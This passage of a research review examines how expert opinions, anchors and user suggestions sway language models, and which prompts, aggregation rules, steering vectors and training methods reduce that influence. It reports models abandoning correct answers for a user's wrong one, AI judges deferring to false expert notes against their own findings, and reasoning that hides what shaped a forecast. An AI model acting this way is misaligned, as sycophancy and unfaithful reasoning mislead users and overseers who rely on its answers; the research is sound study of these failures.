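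Five of the six configurations ended below their original forecasts, and the 95% interval excludes zero for all of these except Gemini on its low setting. This looks like over-correction, though only by a few points in the leading models. Jhang does not identify the cause but mentions the wording of the question and random variation in the original forecasts as possible influences. The averages could also hide larger errors in both directions, so the average change of 0.0 for gpt-oss-120b does not mean that it reproduced each forecast.

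The result also depended on the answer format. When gpt-oss-120b was told to ignore the opinion and gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its average was 6.2 points above the original forecast.

Forecasts about real events are harder to correct because the model may have learned the outcome in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared events from before the models' training cutoffs with later events, whose outcomes the models could not know. If the instruction had worked, the models should have been about equally accurate on both, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

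The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, unlike GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On events that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek's error was slightly higher (0.23 against 0.21).

This experiment also shows that a fact can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't mention it. For the reasoning models, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to later events. Yet the gap between known and unknown events was larger for these models than for the others, at 0.097 against 0.067, so someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the instruction had worked.

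### Naming the bias

A milder approach is to warn the model about a bias without telling it what to disregard. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) tried this in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 warnings such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." The models had to choose the better of two texts. In the test of the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a majority, the prompt claimed that 80% of people preferred one of the texts.

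The researchers ran each pair twice, with the majority favouring a different text each time, and measured how often the model chose the majority's favourite both times. The reminder cut this rate from 52.4% to 26.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 21.4% to 14.2% for GPT-4. Asking for reasons also helped, but less. The reminder barely changed the models' tendency to favour a text because of its position.

Sumita and colleagues tested the effect of a false majority, not anchoring on numbers. A false majority is close to an expert's verdict, so the result is some evidence that a short reminder can help. But their measure cannot detect over-correction, because a model that always chose the text the majority disliked would score 0%, the best possible score.

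The models were also asked to answer as most people would. This raised GPT-3.5's share to 95.5%, which is understandable, since the prompt had just stated what most people thought.

### Three explanations for the failures

Poor self-prediction explains why models can miss their blind answers in either direction. It also fits the finding that they came much closer once they had those answers. It explains the hindsight experiment less convincingly, because most models there came within a few points of their original forecasts on average. Newer models may predict themselves better, or a short everyday situation may be easy to judge afresh.

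Another possibility is that the instruction draws attention to the opinion. An instruction to ignore "the expert's forecast of 60°F" repeats both the number and the mention of an expert, and Niu and colleagues found that even a random word becomes more likely in an answer once it appears in the prompt. But this effect should pull answers towards the opinion, so it can't explain why GPT-4.1's answers moved away from the user's. An experiment with AI judges that can run code and inspect files to check another model's work also suggests that merely mentioning an expert may not matter much.

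In that experiment, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) added a false note to the judge's prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it had failed or succeeded. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting an error had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for that error. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. If the same holds for instructions to ignore an opinion, an instruction that repeats what the expert said is riskier than one that only mentions that there was an expert.

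A model that has learned to use relevant evidence may also keep giving the opinion some weight, because people usually have a reason for including an expert's verdict in a prompt. Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each judge's behaviour with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, it found that the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. These judges didn't need to predict their blind verdict, because they had already worked it out. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still gave the work a failing verdict.

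Such deference can be reasonable, and an instruction that suppresses it has a drawback. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them. They also found that the countermeasures led judges to reject notes that would have corrected mistakes.

Whether a model does better by ignoring an opinion depends on which of its answers it changes. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give an exact condition for yes-or-no questions. If *a* is the share of initial answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers it changes, then

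change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

A model that starts at 90% accuracy, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers but changes 10% of its right ones, gains 2 percentage points and loses 9. To break even, it would have to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate it changes right ones.

Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 medical, scientific and legal questions together with the relevant evidence. After each answer, another assistant, described as a specialist, asserted the opposite without giving a reason. Accuracy fell in every model, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers selectively enough to avoid losing accuracy. Most of these models would therefore have done better to ignore the specialist, though they may have had a sensible reason not to, since they could not know that it disagreed with every answer.

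### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping Tom's guess and changing only the instruction. If emphasis is the problem, "ignore Tom's guess of 60°F" should work less well than "use only last week's temperature". If the problem is that the model lacks a good reason to discard the guess, giving one should help, such as the fact that Yasseri and Reher made the number up. If the model is poor at predicting what it would forecast without the guess, a reason should help much less, but showing it the forecast it made before seeing the guess should bring it back to 68°F. The experiment would also have to test each instruction in a prompt without Tom's guess, to measure any effect of the wording itself.

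Christian and Mazor have run part of this test by supplying blind answers. The models mostly adopted them, which suggests that poor self-prediction was an important cause in those tasks. The judges' deference suggests that reluctance to discard an opinion also matters when it is an expert's verdict. Most of the evidence for poor self-prediction comes from two older models and concerns race, gender and the user's side in a dispute, so the balance between the two causes may be different for expert forecasts in current models.

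### Where instructions help

Instructions seem to work best when the model can form an answer from other material and the instruction identifies that material. The hindsight prompt did this by asking for a prediction from the situation alone. The buyers in Takenami and colleagues' bargaining experiment could also refer to their own target price, though knowing about the seller's tactic fully protected only QwQ.

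Tang and Lin had some success in cases where a specialist disagreed with the model by adding what they call an evidence gate to the prompt. It cut the number of right answers that models abandoned from 171 to 76 when the specialist gave only a verdict. It helped less when the specialist also gave an argument, which the model may treat as evidence itself.

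## What reduces the effect

Leaving an opinion out of the prompt is the surest way to keep it from influencing a model's judgement. Other remedies keep the opinion and change the rest of the prompt, the format of the answer or the model itself. Small changes to the wording, such as asking the model to restate the numbers or to set independent criteria first, have had weak or inconsistent effects. Larger changes can reduce the opinion's influence more, but several also reduce the influence of good advice.

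### Blinding and answering first

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend blinding LLM judges, which means keeping the anchor out of the judge's input. This has little downside in a revision loop, because the judge needs only the new text and the scoring criteria. The writer still needs the last score and the criticism that came with it, so the program can send the score to the writer alone.

Blinding is harder when the opinion is part of the material. A court file contains the prosecutor's demand, and a patient's notes may give an earlier doctor's diagnosis in the same sentence as the symptoms. Someone has to remove the opinion, and clues to it can remain, just as pronouns still revealed a person's gender in some of the redacted prompts in Christian and Mazor's experiment.

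Hiding a physician's opinion from the model can discard useful evidence. A physician who has examined the patient knows things that aren't in the notes. Even on exam questions, where the physician has no such advantage, the accuracy of the small DeepSeek model that Mammen and colleagues tested would be about 30 points lower if it never saw the answers of a physician who is right 90% of the time.

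An answer-first procedure avoids most of this loss. The model answers without the opinion, a program stores the answer, and the program then combines it with the expert's by a fixed rule. For a number, the rule can be the weighted average described earlier. Suppose that a model forecasts 68°F for Ottawa and a forecaster predicts 60°F. Past forecasts show that the model's typical error is 6 degrees and the forecaster's is 8:

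weight of the forecaster = 6² ÷ (6² + 8²) = 0.36

combined forecast = 0.64 × 68 + 0.36 × 60 = 65.1°F

If the two make independent errors, the combined forecast has a typical error of 4.8 degrees, which is lower than either alone. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since a plain average would have a typical error of 5 degrees. For a label, the rule could be to trust whichever source has the better record on that kind of item, or to send every disagreement to a person.

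The procedure needs no extra call to the model, but it needs some record of how accurate both sources have been. It also ignores the expert's reasons, because it uses only the number.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gives a reason not to show the model both answers and let it decide. The study compared a model's changes in confidence after receiving advice with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. When the model could not see its first answer, advice against that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while advice in favour changed it by close to the right amount (1.095 times). The first answer was hidden to avoid a different bias, the model's preference for a choice it has already made. In the pricing experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 could see its own recommendation but still often abandoned it after the user repeated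 a suggestion.

People also move a long way toward advice after committing to an answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. On average, they moved 44% of the way from their first forecast to a human expert's recommendation, a share known as the weight of advice. A second estimate, which counts cases more heavily when the first forecast and the recommendation were far apart, was 55%.

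An operator who has to show a model an opinion can store the model's answer from before it sees the opinion and measure how much the answer changes, even in a single case. If the model's forecast goes from 68°F to 62°F after it reads a prediction of 60°F, it has moved 6 of the 8 degrees toward the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

### Showing opposing opinions

Lou and Sun tried to counter one prediction with another. They put both expert predictions into the same prompt and asked GPT-4 the 12 expert questions again. To see what should happen, suppose that GPT-4 gives each prediction a weight of *w* and leaves the rest to the first hint:

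answer = first hint + w × (lower prediction − first hint) + w × (higher prediction − first hint)

For Ottawa this is 68 − 8*w* + 8*w*, which is 68 for any *w*. GPT-4's average answer was 68.53°F. On the other seven questions with one prediction on each side, GPT-4 also came close to its unanchored answer, and it matched that answer exactly on three of them. The largest difference, relative to the distance between the predictions, was on question 13, where GPT-4 answered 58.74 instead of 59.06, about a quarter of the way to the nearer prediction.

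On the remaining four questions, both predictions were above the first hint. GPT-4's unanchored answer to question 11 was 16, and the regular spacing of the predictions implies that they were 20 and 24. The formula then gives 16 + 4*w* + 8*w*. GPT-4 answered 22, so *w* is 0.5 for each prediction, which leaves no weight for the first hint. For the music video with 234,700 views, the answer rose to 453,543.

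GPT-4's answers therefore still depended on the predictions. A model that ignored both predictions would also have answered 68 for Ottawa, but it would have answered 16 to question 11. The method worked on eight questions because Yasseri and Reher placed the predictions equally far from the hint, which real opinions rarely are. If Sally had guessed 70°F instead of 76°F, and each guess had a weight of 0.45, the forecast would have been 65.3°F.

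A user who wanted to offset an anchor with an invented number would have to know the model's unanchored answer to choose that number, and could then use that answer instead. A real second opinion is more useful because it adds evidence, including evidence of whether the forecasters agree.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates from the same person can be more accurate than taking just one. Jhang tested a version of this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The prompt asked the model for five estimates and a weight for how likely each one was, with the weights adding up to 1. A program then calculated the weighted average.

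One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five, it gave these:

| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer.

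Averaging five estimates that a model writes in one reply may not remove an anchor's effect, because the anchor is in the model's context for every estimate. If the anchor raises each estimate by ten, it also raises their average by ten. The format could still help if it led the model to consider values further from the anchor.

For random numbers, the average anchoring index of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Jhang did not test either change for significance, and the estimates for these two models were already very imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Jhang ran a test planned in advance and found no significant difference.

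The format also made some other answers worse. When a prompt revealed an outcome and then asked how likely it was, the right answer was 100%. On this task, gpt-oss-120b's average error was 10.7 points higher with five estimates than with one, though Sonnet's fell by 4.2 points. On problems with an exact answer under Bayes's rule, the format raised Sonnet's error by about 1 point and Qwen3-8B's by 0.6.

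A later experiment by Jhang suggests that any harm comes from asking the model for weights, not from the averaging. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. In answers the model had already written, using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the same measures by less than 0.07 points. The format is simple to try, but even if it helps one model, it could easily make another worse.

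### Steering a model away from authority

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. Mammen and colleagues built one for expertise in four steps:

1. They collected about 30 questions in each of three fields and wrote correct answers to them in different styles, from a professor's to a high-school student's. In the expert style, CRISPR was "a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system". In the student's, it was a bit like find-and-replace in a Word document.
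2. They ran the answers through the model and stored its activations at every layer. No answer came with a label for who had written it.
3. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the student-style answers from the average for the expert-style ones. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted this vector from its activations, which worked best in the middle third of the layers.

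When a physician endorsed a wrong answer in a medical dataset, subtracting the vector moved the models' accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector made endorsements from people with little expertise more persuasive. The vector came from writing style alone, yet it changed how the models responded to a job title. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of writing style and job titles partly overlap.

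Mammen and colleagues did not report what steering did when the physician was right. It presumably weakens the effect of correct endorsements too, since the vector does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If steering halved the effect of both right and wrong endorsements in the small DeepSeek model, and the physician was right 90% of the time, the model's overall accuracy would fall by about 15 points.

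The vector may also represent formality and technical language, since the expert answers had more of both. Subtracting it could therefore affect the model's own use of technical knowledge. Testing the steered model on questions without an endorsement would show whether it does. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so users of the leading commercial models can't apply it themselves.

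A similar experiment had uneven results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. The researchers removed a direction that separated agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. On one set of questions, the rate at which a model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On a set of mathematics questions, the rate for another model rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The study also measured how often a suggestion helped a model that had been wrong, which the physician experiment left out.

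### Training a model to give the same answer

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contains a suggestion. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5's reasoning and answers to questions that contained no suggestion. They then added a line in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give its original response to the new prompt. The method doesn't require correct answers, because the training target is the model's own original response.

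Before training, a wrong suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose that answer 23 percentage points more often than it otherwise would, and training reduced this to 3 points. The average effect of eight other biases that were not part of the training fell from 43 points to 27. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers to ordinary prompts also reduced the effect of a suggestion, from 23 points to 16, so some of the reduction did not depend on including suggestions in the training.

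Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on activations. Their version penalises the model for the squared difference between its activations with and without the suggestion, over the part of the text that both prompts share. The table shows how often each model avoided a user's wrong answer, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without any suggestion:

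| Model | Avoided, untrained | Avoided, trained on answers | Avoided, trained on activations | MMLU, untrained | MMLU, trained on answers | MMLU, trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
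| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly with little change in general accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, had less room to improve and lost a little accuracy with either method.

All of these tests used wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to ignore every suggestion would have seemed successful. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, checked whether this had happened by training two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four kinds of consistency training. On questions that the models got wrong without a suggestion, they then suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one.

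Before training, the models followed both right and wrong suggestions on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less often. The two drops were similar, with the drop for right suggestions differing from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 points, depending on the model and method. This is consistent with the training goal of giving the same answer with and without a suggestion, since the easiest way to do that is to ignore the suggestion. Models should ignore a random number, but they should give some weight to a competent adviser's suggestion.

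One variant used the correct answers during training to teach the model to follow right suggestions and resist wrong ones, but the influence of both kinds of suggestion still shrank together.

The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and a third method made Llama slightly easier to mislead than before. Training with suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning.

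The training seems to have weakened the influence of suggestions without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues reset the few attention heads that carry a suggestion to the answer to the values they had when the prompt contained no suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

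### Training with claims that are right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn higher rewards. Their prompts contained claims such as "90% of people choose X", which were right in half of the training questions and wrong in the rest. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a bonus for resisting a wrong claim. It lost points for following a wrong claim or rejecting a right one, and got no bonus for agreeing with a right one.

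The balance of right and wrong claims in the training data matters. When the researchers trained only on wrong claims, the model learned to treat a claim as a sign that the claimed answer was wrong. It then kept its answer more often after a wrong majority claim (84.2%, up from 63.6%), but less often after a right one (71.2%, down from 90.4%).

They also tested claims of authority, such as "Research shows X is correct", which were not part of the training. This is the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on questions with two options:

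| Claim | Training | No claim | Right claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Before | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Majority | After | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Authority | Before | 77.0% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Authority | After | 84.4% | 87.9% | 75.6% |

The training worked for majority claims. Wrong ones lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and only 1.1 afterwards, and correct ones still raised it. For authority claims, accuracy rose in every condition after training, but it rose most when there was no claim, so the drop caused by a wrong claim grew from 3.9 points to 8.8.

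Wang and colleagues still count the training as a success against authority bias, because the share of answers that stayed the same after a wrong claim rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. Each question had two options, so an answer could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the figures all cover the same questions, the wrong claim turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 18% of them both before and after training, and the improvement came from fewer answers changing from wrong to right.

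The method did better on two other datasets. It reduced the drop in score caused by a wrong claim of authority from 33 to 26 points on the medical questions in MedQA, and from 53.5 to 42 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Most of the effect remained on both. None of the claims named a particular expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would distinguish a physician from a first-year student.

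Even at its best, this training teaches a model that a claim is no more reliable than a coin toss, because that was true in training. Developers could teach a model how much to trust different experts by varying how often each kind of expert is right and rewarding only accuracy. The model would then have a reason to follow the physician more than the student.

### How to test a remedy

A good test compares a model with and without the remedy in three situations: when no expert gives an opinion, when an expert is right and when an expert is wrong. These invented results show why it takes all six figures:

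| Prompt | No expert | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 90% | 45% |
| With the remedy | 70% | 75% | 65% |

In a study that used only wrong experts, the remedy would raise accuracy from 45% to 65%. But if the expert is right 80% of the time, the remedy lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 73%. It improves accuracy only if the expert is right less than about 57% of the time. Someone who knows roughly how reliable their experts are can do this calculation for their own case if the study reports accuracy separately for right and wrong experts.

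The column without an expert is just as important. If the remedy had raised accuracy there from 70% to 85%, a score of 65% with a wrong expert would be 20 points below the model's own level, not much better than the original drop of 25 points. The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues gave to GPT-4.1 had this kind of side effect.

For numerical answers, a study should report the average error along with the anchoring index. A prompt that made GPT-4 repeat last week's temperature every time would reduce the index to 0 without making GPT-4 a good forecaster. Testing a remedy with both a random number and an expert's estimate would show whether it removes only unjustified influence.

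The test should also move the opinion to a new place in the prompt, with questions, wordings and kinds of expert that were not used to develop the remedy. It should score the answers the model writes, because Gupta and colleagues found that the answer suggested by the first token's probabilities differed from the written one on up to a fifth of prompts.

Results should also report how many extra tokens a remedy uses. In the test on a single summary, the chain-of-thought instruction used 17.7% more tokens per call than the plain prompt and the warning used 6.2% more, but neither reduced the shift.
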